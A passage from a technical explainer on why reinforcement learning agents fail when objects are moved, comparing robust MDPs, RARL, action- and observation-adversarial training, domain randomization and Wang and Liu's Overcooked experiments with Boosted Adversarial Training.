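from any start. With γ = 0.99 this is 198δ, so errors of up to 0.001 in the values can cost about 0.2 in return. The bound is useful only if someone can limit the error in every state, including the states that no training episode has visited.

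A deep reinforcement learning agent can't sweep through 3.5 billion arrangements. It adjusts a neural network on the states it visits, and the same weights produce its behaviour in every other state. In a new arrangement it extrapolates, which may work well. A network that has learned to handle an onion on one counter may cope with an onion on the next one, while a table with a separate entry for every state would have no information about the new state. But fitting the Bellman equation in the visited states does not determine the network's output in the others. Witty and colleagues found inflated reward predictions in their Amidar agent, which are the kind of error that stays uncorrected in states the agent doesn't visit.

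The theory also assumes that the policy can choose its action in each state independently, which a network with limited capacity may not be able to do. If the network can't represent the best action in every arrangement, improving its behaviour in one may worsen its behaviour in another. Training will then tend to favour the common arrangements, because they contribute most to the average return.

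The agent also gains experience in states it reaches after the start. Grand-Clément counts the visits to a state over a whole episode, with later visits discounted. This count is the state's starting probability plus γ times the flow into it from states visited one step earlier. The agent can therefore get plenty of practice in a state where it never starts, if its actions often lead there. For example, a cook who explores at random will sometimes put an onion on an empty counter, even if no episode starts with one there.

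### How much does a small training loss guarantee?

Uniform optimality gives one guarantee for an imperfect policy. Let μ be the distribution of training starts and μ′ the distribution of new starts. Define the loss of policy π from state s as L(s) = v\*(s) − v^π(s), the shortfall from the best achievable return. The loss is never negative, because no policy can exceed v\* from any state.

Suppose the average loss over the training starts is at most ε. Then, as long as every new start has a positive probability under μ,

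$$\sum_s \mu'(s)L(s)=\sum_s \frac{\mu'(s)}{\mu(s)}\,\mu(s)L(s)\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\max_s\frac{\mu'(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

The maximum is over the states that can be new starts. No term in the sum is negative, so replacing each ratio with the largest one cannot decrease the sum. The loss over the new starts is therefore at most ε times the largest factor by which any start has become more common.

For a task in which returns lie between 0 and 1, an average training loss of ε = 0.01 gives these bounds:

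| New starts | Largest ratio | Loss is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Same frequencies as in training | 1 | 0.01 |
| No arrangement more than twice as common as before | 2 | 0.02 |
| Always one arrangement, seen in 1 of 50 training episodes | 50 | 0.5 |
| Always one arrangement, seen in 1 of 1,000 training episodes | 1,000 | 10 |
| An arrangement that training never used | Undefined | No bound |

A bound of 10 is uninformative when the maximum return is 1. A policy could fail completely in ten arrangements, each with a training probability of 1 in 1,000, and be perfect in all the others. Its average training loss would be 0.01. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 in one of these rare arrangements, the average training loss would have to be at most 0.0001.

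This is a worst-case bound, and a network that generalises well may do much better. It also limits only the loss, and the return may fall further if the new arrangement makes the task harder.

A similar argument covers states the agent reaches during an episode. Suppose that, under the trained policy, a fraction q of training episodes are in state s at step t. If the agent switched to optimal behaviour whenever it was in s at that step, its average return would rise by γᵗqL(s). This rise is at most ε, because the average training return is within ε of the optimum. The loss from s is therefore at most ε/(γᵗq). If one episode in ten has a certain onion on the counter at step 100, with everything else the same, and γ = 0.99, the bound on the loss from that state is about 0.27. Practice during episodes can protect against a changed start, but only if the finished policy still visits the state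 fairly often.

The bound on new starts also holds for rectangular robust MDPs with a uniformly optimal memoryless policy, if worst-case values replace ordinary ones. It fails for the linked uncertainty in the five-state example. There, the policy with y = ½ has no loss over the random starts, and always starting in s₁ doubles that state's probability. The bound would therefore be 2 × 0 = 0, but the actual loss is ½.

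### When the agent cannot see the arrangement

So far the policy's input has included the whole state. Suppose instead that a robot has to fetch a bowl from one of two closed cupboards and has time to open only one. The bowl is in the left cupboard in 80% of training episodes. The robot earns a reward of 1 if it finds the bowl and 0 otherwise.

A robot that knew the bowl's position would always succeed. But the two arrangements look the same from outside, so the robot has to use the same rule for both. When the bowl is on the left 80% of the time, the best rule is to always open the left cupboard, which succeeds in 80% of episodes. If the household starts keeping the bowl on the right 80% of the time, that rule succeeds in only 20% of episodes, while always opening the right cupboard would succeed in 80%. When the robot can't tell the arrangements apart, the best policy therefore depends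 on the distribution of starting states, even with perfect training.

This is consistent with the theorem. The state includes the bowl's position, and a uniformly optimal policy exists, but the robot can't follow it without knowing that position. It can't choose its actions in the two states independently, much as Nature couldn't in the five-state example.

The bound on new starts still applies if one measures the loss against a robot that can see the bowl. The average training loss is 0.2, and the right-hand cupboard has become four times as common, so the new loss is at most 0.8, which is also the actual loss. However, more training can't reduce the 0.2, because no rule without information about the bowl does better.

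Memory helps if the robot gets more than one attempt. Grand-Clément's example of a hidden parameter can be read as a version of this task in which the bowl returns to the same cupboard after each attempt. The robot chooses a cupboard at every second step, and a correct choice earns a reward of 1 on the next step. With γ = 0.9, the best policy without memory opens each cupboard half the time and guarantees an expected return of about 2.37. A policy that guesses at random once and then remembers where the bowl was guarantees about 4.29, because a wrong first guess reduces the return by only 0.9. A robot that knows the right cupboard from the start gets about 4.74.

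An agent with memory can, in effect, track how likely each arrangement is given what it has observed so far, and this set of probabilities is its *belief*. If the belief counts as the state, one rule is again optimal from every starting belief. But a trained agent's starting belief usually comes from the frequencies in training. When those frequencies change, the agent begins with the wrong belief and corrects it only as it makes new observations. The grid agent that Wibowo and colleagues tested could have this problem because its view is narrow. More episodes with the old frequencies would not help such an agent, but a wider view would, since it would no longer have to guess.

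## What do robust training methods guard against, and is a moved object included?

A small average loss over the training starts guarantees little about how well a policy performs in an arrangement not used in training. Robust training could help if its adversary created such arrangements or other difficulties that call for the same skills. Whether the adversary can do so depends on what it can change, which may be the dynamics, the forces on the agent's body, the actions the agent carries out or the observations the agent receives. A related method varies the physics at random instead of using an adversary.

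### Worst-case dynamics

Many algorithms learn Q(s,a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An ordinary update sets Q(s,a) to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A robust MDP update uses the worst next-state distribution in an uncertainty set:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')$$

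The uncertainty set is usually a ball containing every distribution within some distance σ of the *nominal* one, the distribution in the training environment. The adversary can therefore change where any action leads, separately for each state and action, but not where the episode starts. This is still the usual formulation. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) includes an initial state distribution in its definition of an MDP, but its worst case covers only the transition probabilities.

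Searching a whole ball is rarely practical with a neural network. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019) replaced the ball with three altered versions of a simulator. In a task where a cart balances a pole, for example, the three versions had different pole lengths. The agent acted only in the normal simulator, but each update computed the next state that each altered version would have produced and used the lowest of the three states' values. Across nine control tasks, the robust agents did better than ordinary ones in altered versions that neither had encountered in training.

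Other methods don't need several simulators. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney et al., 2023) records ordinary transitions and alters the next states afterwards, when it computes the update. *Revisiting Domain Randomization via Relaxed State-Adversarial Policy Optimization* (Lien, Hsieh and Wang, 2023) starts from a similar update, which replaces the next state with the lowest-value state within a distance σ. Both updates change the state itself rather than the agent's observation of it, but only in the calculation, so the training episodes run as normal.

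### A trained opponent that pushes

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second neural network to push the agent while it learned. In a task with a one-legged hopping robot, for example, this opponent applied a force to the foot. The method, known as RARL, is a zero-sum game between the agent's policy μ and the adversary's policy ν:

$$\max_{\mu}\;\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\Bigr],\qquad a_t\sim\mu(s_t),\quad b_t\sim\nu(s_t)$$

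Here a is the agent's action and b is the force. The agent and the adversary take turns learning, each for a number of iterations while the other's policy stays fixed. The designers choose where the forces act and limit their size, because a strong enough adversary could always stop the agent from succeeding.

RARL uses forces because many modelling errors have the same effect as an extra force. Higher friction, for instance, acts like a force that opposes motion at the point of contact. When Pinto and colleagues changed the robots' mass and friction after training, the RARL agents coped better than ordinary ones. Moving a bowl, by contrast, changes where a robot's arm should go but not how the arm responds to its motors. None of the five RARL tasks included a loose object, so the experiments could not test the effect of moving one.

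### Actions that go wrong

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary interfere with the agent's actions. They define two versions, which share one objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\bar\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,u_t)\Bigr]$$

The agent chooses a, the adversary chooses ā, and the environment carries out u. In the *probabilistic action robust MDP* (PR-MDP), u is ā with probability α and a otherwise, which resembles an occasional sudden shove. In the *noisy action robust MDP* (NR-MDP), u is always the blend (1 − α)a + αā, which resembles a steady force such as extra weight. Blending only makes sense for numerical actions like motor torques, so it doesn't apply to the kitchen, where the actions are discrete choices such as "move left" and "interact".

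Both networks learn by gradient steps. In the main PR-MDP experiments, α was 0.1, and the agent made ten updates for each update of the adversary.

Tessler and colleagues prove that a PR-MDP is a special case of a robust MDP. Its uncertainty set comes entirely from the agent's own actions, so the adversary can only cause transitions that the agent could have caused by choosing differently. It can put an onion on a kitchen counter, because a cook can do that, but it can't move a wall. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't handle every kind of worst case. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) make the same point about NR-MDPs in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, noting that an adversary that works only through actions can't reproduce, for example, large changes in the mass of a robot's joints.

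### False observations

In a *state-adversarial MDP* (SA-MDP), which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced, the adversary ν works like the sensor attacker described earlier. It picks each false state from an allowed set B(s), usually a small neighbourhood of the true state s. The objective is

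$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu:\;\nu(s)\in B(s)}\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Bigr],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s_t)),\quad s_{t+1}\sim P_0(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Zhang and colleagues show that there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every state, even though an ordinary MDP always has one. The adversary can make different states look the same, which forces the policy to act the same way in each. The robot with two closed cupboards had the same problem.

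Instead of solving the game exactly, they add a penalty during training when the policy's action probabilities differ between s and the states in B(s). The justification is a bound. The most that the worst false observations can cost, from any state, is

$$\kappa\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\bigr),\qquad \kappa=2\Bigl[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Bigr]R_{\max}$$

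R_max is the largest reward in absolute value. D_TV is the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, κ is about 19,800, but no policy can lose more than 100. The bound is therefore uninformative unless the action probabilities differ by less than about 0.005 in total variation distance. It doesn't guarantee much, but it is a reason to prefer policies that react little to small changes in their input.

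ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) trains the agent against a stronger opponent. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) use the fact that, for a fixed policy, finding the worst false observations is an MDP. The adversary's action is the state it shows the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore train the adversary, and training alternates between the agent and the adversary, as in RARL. In two locomotion tasks, an earlier attack made the simulated robots stop, while the learned adversary made them run the wrong way.

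RADIAL needs no trained adversary. Oikarinen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, calculate limits on how far input noise can change the network's output, and build the training loss from those limits. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) gives the central inequality for a Q-learning agent:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{standard}}(s+\delta)\;\le\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(s;\varepsilon)\qquad\text{whenever }\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

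Training reduces the right-hand side, which keeps the ordinary loss low for all noise up to size ε. A second version, which worked better in practice, computes the range of Q-values each action could have under such noise and penalises overlap between the ranges. This makes it harder for noise to change which action has the highest Q-value.

None of these methods involves moving an object. Zhang and colleagues point out that changing the pixels of an Atari game doesn't change where an object is in the game.

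The penalty on differing actions could even do harm. Suppose B(s) covers false bowl positions up to 3 cm from the true one. The penalty then trains the policy to reach for nearly the same spot when the observed position shifts by 3 cm. If the bowl has really moved 3 cm, a wide gripper may still grasp it, but a narrow one will miss. If the bowl has moved 14 cm, its new position is outside B(s), so the penalty does not directly affect how the policy responds.

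Protection against small numerical noise doesn't always extend to other changes in the image. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) found that ordinary agents were more robust to changes in brightness, contrast or rotation than agents trained by RADIAL or by the Q-learning version of the SA-MDP method.

### Randomised physics

Domain randomization has no adversary. The designer chooses a distribution D over physical parameters ξ, such as mass and friction, and the agent maximises its average return:

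$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim D}\bigl[J(\pi;\,P_\xi,\,s^a_0,\,s^e_0)\bigr]$$

Vinitsky and colleagues warn that a policy with a high average return can still do poorly at some parameter values, because it may give up return there to gain more elsewhere.

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to push an object to a target, using only simulations with randomized physics. The real arm then succeeded from random initial configurations. Randomizing the physics doesn't by itself change where the object starts, so this result alone doesn't show that it made the arm robust to moved objects. Showing that would require a comparison with an arm trained from the same starts with fixed physics.

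The methods also differ in whether the disturbance happens in the training episodes or only in the calculations:

| Method | What changes | Does it happen in the episode? |
|---|---|---|
| Robust MDP update | Where each action leads | Usually only in the calculation |
| RARL | Forces on chosen parts of the body | Yes |
| PR-MDP, NR-MDP | The action carried out | Yes |
| SA-MDP penalty, RADIAL | The observation | Only in the loss |
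| ATLA | The observation | Yes, but only in what the policy receives |
| Domain randomization | Mass, friction and similar parameters | Yes, for the whole episode |

### When the state includes the object's position

Suppose first that the state includes the bowl's coordinates, as it normally would in an MDP. Moving the bowl before the start then changes only the starting state, as with the leftover onion. The transition kernel is still the nominal one, which is in the ball even when σ = 0. Increasing the radius σ adds other kernels to the ball but no starting states, so no value of σ represents the moved bowl.

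A ball can still contain kernels that move the bowl partway through an episode. With total variation distance, the adversary can divert a probability of up to σ from the normal next state to any other state, including one with the bowl across the room. However, it will pick the state with the lowest value of all, V_min, whatever the agent has just done. If the nominal dynamics are deterministic, so that action a always leads from s to the same s′, the robust update becomes

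$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma(1-\sigma)\,V(s')+\gamma\sigma\,V_{\min}$$

The last term is the same for every state and action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The rest is an ordinary update with a smaller discount factor, γ(1 − σ). With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary agent with a discount factor of 0.891, so it gives less weight to future rewards but learns nothing about bowls.

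This equivalence depends on deterministic dynamics and a radius that is the same everywhere. If the nominal dynamics are random, the adversary first takes probability away from the best next states, and the robust policy can differ in ways the equivalence doesn't cover.

### One displaced wall

Now suppose the state leaves out the arrangement. For example, an agent moves on a grid of nine cells, numbered 1 to 3 in the top row, 4 to 6 in the middle and 7 to 9 at the bottom, and the state is just the agent's cell. The agent starts in cell 4, can move up, down, left or right, and earns one point for every step it spends in cell 6. A thin wall stands between cells 2 and 5. If the agent walks into this wall or the edge of the grid, it stays where it is.

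The best policy goes right twice and then stays in cell 6 by walking into the edge. With γ = 0.9, its return is 8.1. If someone moves the wall to stand between cells 5 and 6, the same policy gets to cell 5 and walks into the wall forever, for a return of 0. A detour through cells 1, 2 and 3 would reach cell 6 in four moves and earn about 6.6.

Moving the wall changes the outcome of only four of the 36 combinations of a cell and a move. Going right from 5 and left from 6 now fail, while going up from 5 and down from 2 now succeed. In each of these four cases, the probability of the old next state falls from 1 to 0, so the total variation distance between the old and new next-state distributions is 1, the maximum. In the other 32 cases, the distance is 0.

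No ball with σ < 1 contains the new grid. The ball with σ = 0.1 contains a grid whose wall blocks the agent one time in ten, but the right response there is to try again, which doesn't help when the wall is solid. The ball with σ = 0.5 contains a grid whose wall blocks the agent half the time, and also grids where every move from every cell has a 50% chance of sending the agent to the far corner. The ball with σ = 1 contains the grid with the moved wall, along with every other possible grid, including those where the agent can never reach cell 6. Every policy then has a worst-case return of 0 from cell 4, so the objective doesn't distinguish good policies from bad ones.

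Every radius σ below 1 gives a policy that gets stuck when the wall moves. Because the nominal grid is deterministic, the robust policy for any such σ is the best ordinary policy for some smaller discount factor. In this grid, that policy always takes the shortest path, because reaching cell 6 sooner still gives a higher return when the discount factor is smaller.

*Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a general dilemma for robust MDPs. Realistic changes form an irregular region, and a ball around the nominal dynamics is either too small to cover it or so large that the policy becomes too cautious. A designer could avoid the dilemma by using a large radius only for the four affected moves, since the definition Queeney and colleagues use allows a different radius for each state and action. But the designer would then have to know where the wall might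 go, and with that knowledge it would be simpler to use a set that contains just the two grids. The detour through cells 1, 2 and 3 is open in both grids and guarantees a return of about 6.6.

### Does another distance help?

How one measures the difference between two distributions affects which changes a ball can contain. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is a common choice:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_0)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\ln\frac{p(s')}{p_0(s')}$$

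If p gives some probability to a state where p₀ gives none, the fraction has a zero in the denominator and the divergence is infinite. Environments in a KL ball can therefore make the training environment's possible outcomes more or less likely, but they can't add new ones. The nine-cell grid has only one possible outcome for each move, so a KL ball of any size around it contains only the original grid. Robust training with a KL ball would be the same as ordinary training.

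The *Wasserstein distance* measures how much probability has to move and how far. If we measure distance in cells, it is 1 when the agent's next position in the grid always shifts by one cell, and 0.5 when it shifts half the time. The Wasserstein distance belongs to a family called *optimal transport costs*. Queeney and colleagues note that this family also includes total variation, where every change of state has the same cost. These costs remain finite even when two distributions share no outcomes, as long as each individual change has a finite cost.

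| Distance | "Right" from cell 5, old grid to new | What else a large enough ball contains |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 | Any move leads anywhere |
| Wasserstein, in cells | 1 | A one-cell push after every move |
| KL divergence | Infinite | No finite ball is large enough |

A little randomness makes KL more useful, but only for some changes. Suppose that each unblocked move fails one time in ten and leaves the agent where it was. After a wall is added between cells 5 and 6, trying to move between them always leaves the agent in place. That outcome used to have probability 0.1, so the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3. Removing the old wall, however, lets the agent move up from cell 5 to cell 2, which used to be impossible, so that divergence is still infinite. A KL ball can therefore include the addition of a wall but not the removal of one. Using a radius of ln 10 for every move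 would also include a grid where the agent can never move.

In a small grid, a push of one cell, the smallest possible change of position, is enough to undo any move. Lien and colleagues trained an agent against the worst such push in a grid with a goal and a trap, and it learned to walk towards the trap. The updates always used the value of the worst neighbouring cell, so the high value of the goal never spread to the cells around it. To remedy this, they blend the worst-case transition kernel with the nominal one.

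An optimal transport ball can also include a moved object whose coordinates are in the state, but only if the chosen cost allows it. Herremans and colleagues use the straight-line distance between the predicted next state and the altered one, which would let an adversary nudge a bowl as easily as an arm. In their experiments, Queeney and colleagues divide each coordinate's altered change by its normal change, subtract 1, square the result and average over all the coordinates. Making a leg swing 10% further than usual therefore has a small cost. A bowl at rest has a normal change of zero, so moving it at all means dividing by zero, and the cost is infinite. This suits the control tasks in the experiments, but it would rule out moving any object that the agent isn't already moving.

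### Protection by accident

Robust training may still prepare an agent for moved objects if the disturbances happen to move them. A shove to a robot's arm can knock a bowl aside, and the agent then has to finish the task with the bowl in its new place.

In the kitchen, a PR-MDP adversary could rearrange things more directly. When a cook carrying an onion stands beside an empty counter, the adversary can put the onion there in two steps, by turning the cook towards the counter and then interacting. With α = 0.1, it will control two steps in a row about four times in a game of 400 steps. Any arrangement it produces is reachable, so it is the kind of environmental state that Wang and Liu consider. How often the adversary misplaces an onion depends on what else it could do with those steps. If walking the cook away from the pot would lower the score more, it will learn to do that instead, and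 the agent will get little practice with misplaced onions.

This kind of practice requires a disturbance during the episode. In the methods of Mankowitz and colleagues and Queeney and colleagues, the agent acts in the normal environment throughout training, so nothing shoves the bowl. Tessler and colleagues tested how much real interference matters by letting the agent act alone while it still learned from the robust objective. PR-MDP training needed both the interference and the objective to improve performance. For NR-MDPs, the objective alone produced most of the benefit. The experiment did not involve moved objects, but it suggests that what happens during the episodes can matter as much as the objective.

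A policy trained under disturbances can also learn habits that do harm once the disturbances stop. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to walk east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always blows from the north, the robot learns to push north against it, and may still do so on a calm day and lose its balance. They therefore train the agent against a population of adversaries so that it can't rely on any one of them. A test with a moved object and normal physics is like the calm day because the robot has to deal with the new arrangement without the disturbances it learned to expect.

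### A theorem about hidden causes

Ding and colleagues study misleading correlations and prove that in some problems, ordinary robust MDPs fail at every radius. A self-driving car, for example, may meet heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night because of human activity that it can't observe. This activity is a *confounder*, a hidden variable that affects several parts of the state. If the car's policy learns to judge traffic by brightness, it may fail on a busy night.

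In their alternative, the *robust state-confounded MDP*, a hidden variable c influences each transition. The adversary can change how likely each value of c is, but not what c does. Their Theorem 2 covers episodes of T ≥ 2 steps in which c is either 0 or 1. The adversary can change the distribution of c by a total variation distance of up to σ₂, where σ₂ is more than ½ and at most 1. According to the theorem, there are problems of this kind and starting distributions for which

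$$\tilde V(\pi_{\text{conf}})-\tilde V(\pi_{\sigma_1})\;\ge\;\frac{T}{8}\qquad\text{for every }\sigma_1\in[0,1]$$

Here π_conf is the best policy for the state-confounded problem, π_σ₁ is the best policy for an ordinary robust MDP with radius σ₁, and Ṽ is each policy's return under the worst distribution of c.

The proof constructs a problem with four states. The agent starts in [0,0], where it earns 1 in the first step. Its first action then takes it to a state where it stays for the remaining T − 1 steps:

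| Hidden variable | After action 0 | After action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0, always the case in training | [0,0], reward 1 per step | [0,1], reward 0 |
| c = 1 | [1,0], reward 0 | [1,1], reward 1 per step |

In training, action 0 earns T in total and action 1 earns 1. The adversary in the ordinary robust MDP can divert some probability to a state with no reward, but it can do this after either action, so action 0 remains better. It could also send the agent to [1,1] after action 1, as happens when c = 1, but it never will because that would raise the return. Optimizing for the worst case over the ball therefore never favors action 1.

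Suppose c = 1 with probability q when the agent is tested. Action 0 then earns 1 + (T − 1)(1 − q) on average. A policy that picks between the actions with equal probability averages 1 + (T − 1)/2 for any q, which is the best guarantee available. With T = 100 and q = 0.75, the averages are 25.75 and 50.5. The difference of 24.75 is well above T/8 = 12.5.

The proof does not cover everything in the theorem's statement. It uses a distribution with q = ¾, which the adversary can reach only if σ₂ is at least ¾. In this problem the exact gap is (T − 1)(σ₂ − ½), so with σ₂ = 0.6 it is 0.1(T − 1), which is less than T/8 for every T. Another problem might give the bound for such values of σ₂. There is also an exception at σ₁ = 1, where both actions have the same worst-case return, so whether the robust policy fails depends on how the solver breaks the tie.

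The theorem is relevant to moved objects only when the agent can't see the arrangement. The four-state problem is much like the one with two closed cupboards, if c records which cupboard holds the bowl. The agent always starts in the same visible state, and c, which is hidden, determines which action is correct. If the agent could see c, it would choose correctly every time and earn T in both cases, so the construction doesn't apply to a bowl that someone moved in plain view.

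The result is also proved with a single suitable problem, so it does not show how many real tasks are similar. The comparison favours the state-confounded policy because its designers knew which hidden variable might change and by how much. Protecting against that change also lowers the policy's reward when c = 0, as it always was in training. Tossing a coin then earns 50.5 over 100 steps, while the policy that fails the test earns 100.

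## What happened when robust training was tested in a rearranged kitchen?

Training against disturbances might protect an agent from a changed arrangement by accident, but no one can tell from theory how often that happens. Wang and Liu measured it in the Overcooked kitchen by adding up to three objects before the game began. They compared ordinary agents with agents trained with RADIAL, with varied starts, or with a new method called Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT).

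Earlier studies had suggested that extra objects cause trouble in this game. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) wrote small tests with an obvious right answer, such as playing on as normal when an unlikely number of objects lies on the counters. None of their trained agents scored above 65%, while a hand-designed planning program passed 86% of the tests about unusual states. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) report that when a person put plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept putting down and picking up an onion, although they could do every step needed to make more soup. Wang and Liu also saw more lost competence than goal misgeneralization.

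### Six kitchens and up to three extra objects

Wang and Liu used six kitchens of varying difficulty. In each one they trained five agents by *self-play*, where a single policy controls both cooks, and five by *fictitious co-play*, where the agent learns alongside a pool of already trained partners. The twelve partners in the pool came from four separately trained agents, each saved at three levels of skill. Every agent trained with PPO for 10 million steps from the normal start with bare counters.

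Each test start differed from the normal one by at most three changes, each of which put an onion or a dish on a counter or some onions in a pot. Wang and Liu tested each agent on 40 random starts and on 10 that a search method had picked to cause trouble. They ran 100 games of 800 steps from every start and averaged the scores.

Clearing away three extra objects should take only a small part of the 800 steps, since a cook can put a stray onion in the pot and use a stray dish for the next soup. The best agents in the study averaged 293 points from random starts, so the difficulty of these starts doesn't explain a score close to zero.

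### How the search picks its objects

Playing out every possible start would take too long. In a kitchen with ten free counters, for example, there are 960 ways to put an onion or a dish on exactly three of them, which makes 96,000 games at 100 games each. Wang and Liu instead look for objects that would make the policy depart from its usual actions. They record normal games and note the policy's most probable action, a\*, at each step. They then estimate the probability of that same action if the extra object had been there:

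$$\pi(a_t^*\mid s_t^a,\hat s_t^e)\;\approx\;\pi(a_t^*\mid s_t^a,s_t^e)+g_t\cdot\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\hat s_0^e-s_0^e$$

Here g_t is a derivative, the rate at which the probability changes with the environmental part of the policy's input, and Δ is the change made to the starting state. Adding up the predicted falls in probability over all the recorded steps gives the score of an altered start:

$$J(\hat s_0^e)=-\sum_t g_t\cdot\Delta$$

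Suppose a cook normally steps left with probability 0.9, and the derivative of that probability with respect to the input "onion on the corner counter" is −0.3. An onion there changes the input from 0 to 1, so the predicted probability falls to 0.6, and this step adds 0.3 to the score.

The formula is linear, so the score for three objects is the sum of their separate scores. The search computes one score for each object in each place and combines the highest ones. The example with ten counters requires 20 scores for onions and dishes, plus a few for the pots. The search leaves out any change that already occurs often in the recorded games, since the agent will have had practice with it.

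The formula uses Δ, the change at the start of the game, at every later step, which assumes that the extra onion stays on its counter throughout. Wang and Liu make this assumption only for starts that succeed in disabling the agent, where it is plausible because an agent stuck in a corner won't move the onion. However, the search has to use the assumption before anyone knows which starts those are. The assumption is weakest for onions in a pot, since pots fill and empty all the time in normal play.

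The score is a rough guide in other ways too. A derivative describes the effect of small changes, and adding an onion is a large one. With a derivative of −1.5, the predicted probability in the example would be −0.6, which is impossible. When the policy assigns one action a probability close to 1, the derivative is usually close to zero, even if an extra onion would change the action. The recorded games all follow the usual course, so the score doesn't measure what happens after the first wrong move.

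Even so, in the first round of tests, the chosen starts lowered scores more than random starts did in all six kitchens, for both kinds of agent. Self-play agents scored close to zero in two kitchens, Double Counters and Matrix. Starts chosen for one agent also lowered the other four agents' scores more than random starts did, so separately trained agents share some weaknesses. Random starts lowered scores more when Wang and Liu left out the changes that were common in normal play, which suggests that unfamiliarity causes much of the drop.

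The scores for chosen starts are averages over ten bad starts, and the search isn't guaranteed to find the worst one, so the true worst-case score could be lower.

### The scores

For the main comparison, Wang and Liu gave the ordinary agents extra training from the normal start, so that BAT couldn't score higher merely because it had trained for longer. The varied-start agents trained on the same mixture of starts as BAT. The table shows scores averaged over the six kitchens.

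| Training | Normal start | Random extra objects | Chosen extra objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, trained further | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| Fictitious co-play, trained further | 393 | 76 | 32 |
| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starts | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| BAT, from self-play agents | 418 | 249 | 164 |
| BAT, from co-play agents | 454 | 293 | 194 |

Each soup is worth 20 points, so the further-trained self-play agents' scores fell from the equivalent of about 19 soups per game to less than one when the search chose the objects.

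The scores for random objects may matter more in practice, because objects in a real kitchen can end up in the wrong place by accident. The same agents still lost 88% of their normal score, even though nobody picked those objects to cause trouble. RADIAL agents lost 74% from random starts, varied-start agents 48%, and BAT agents that began as self-play agents 40%.

In the first round, co-play agents handled the extra objects better than self-play agents, perhaps because their partners had led them into more varied situations. They were still slightly ahead on average after the further training, which was in self-play. But in Matrix they averaged one point per game from the chosen starts, equivalent to one soup every twenty games.

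The averages hide large differences between kitchens. These are the scores from chosen starts, with standard errors:

| Kitchen | Self-play, trained further | RADIAL | Varied starts | BAT, from self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 37 ± 6 | 103 ± 9 | 221 ± 11 | 197 ± 11 |
| Cross | 5 ± 1 | 51 ± 7 | 91 ± 8 | 196 ± 16 |
| Double Rings | 39 ± 6 | 15 ± 3 | 154 ± 14 | 138 ± 15 |
| Double Counters | 9 ± 3 | 53 ± 7 | 88 ± 7 | 99 ± 12 |
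| Matrix | 11 ± 3 | 15 ± 4 | 106 ± 8 | 108 ± 12 |
| Clear Div. | 5 ± 1 | 25 ± 6 | 114 ± 16 | 248 ± 15 |

From chosen starts, varied-start agents outscored BAT agents in Coordination Ring and Double Rings, though by margins that could be due to chance. BAT agents led overall only because they scored more than twice as much in Cross and Clear Div. Over the other four kitchens, varied-start agents averaged 142 points and BAT agents 135. BAT's lead was firmer with random objects and from the normal start, as its agents did better in all six kitchens under both conditions.

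### How Boosted Adversarial Training works

The obvious remedy for starts where the agent fails is *adversarial fine-tuning*, which means training it further from those starts. Wang and Liu argue that this can stall. PPO makes an action more likely when it leads to more reward than a second network, the *critic*, predicted. If every game from some start scores zero, the critic learns to predict zero, so no action does better than predicted and the agent learns nothing from playing more games.

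The further-trained self-play agents came close to this in Cross, where they made about one soup every four games from the chosen starts. BAT therefore uses supervised learning to get the agent working again before returning to reinforcement learning.

The first stage begins with the trained policy π and its critic V, and adjusts copies of them, π_s and V_s. Wang and Liu record 20 games, or 16,000 steps, from the normal start. They then edit the recorded states to add the extra objects, again assuming that these stay in place. One loss keeps the new policy close to the old one in the unedited states s:

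$$\mathcal{L}_o=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_s(\cdot\mid s)\bigr)+|V(s)-V_s(s)|\Bigr]$$

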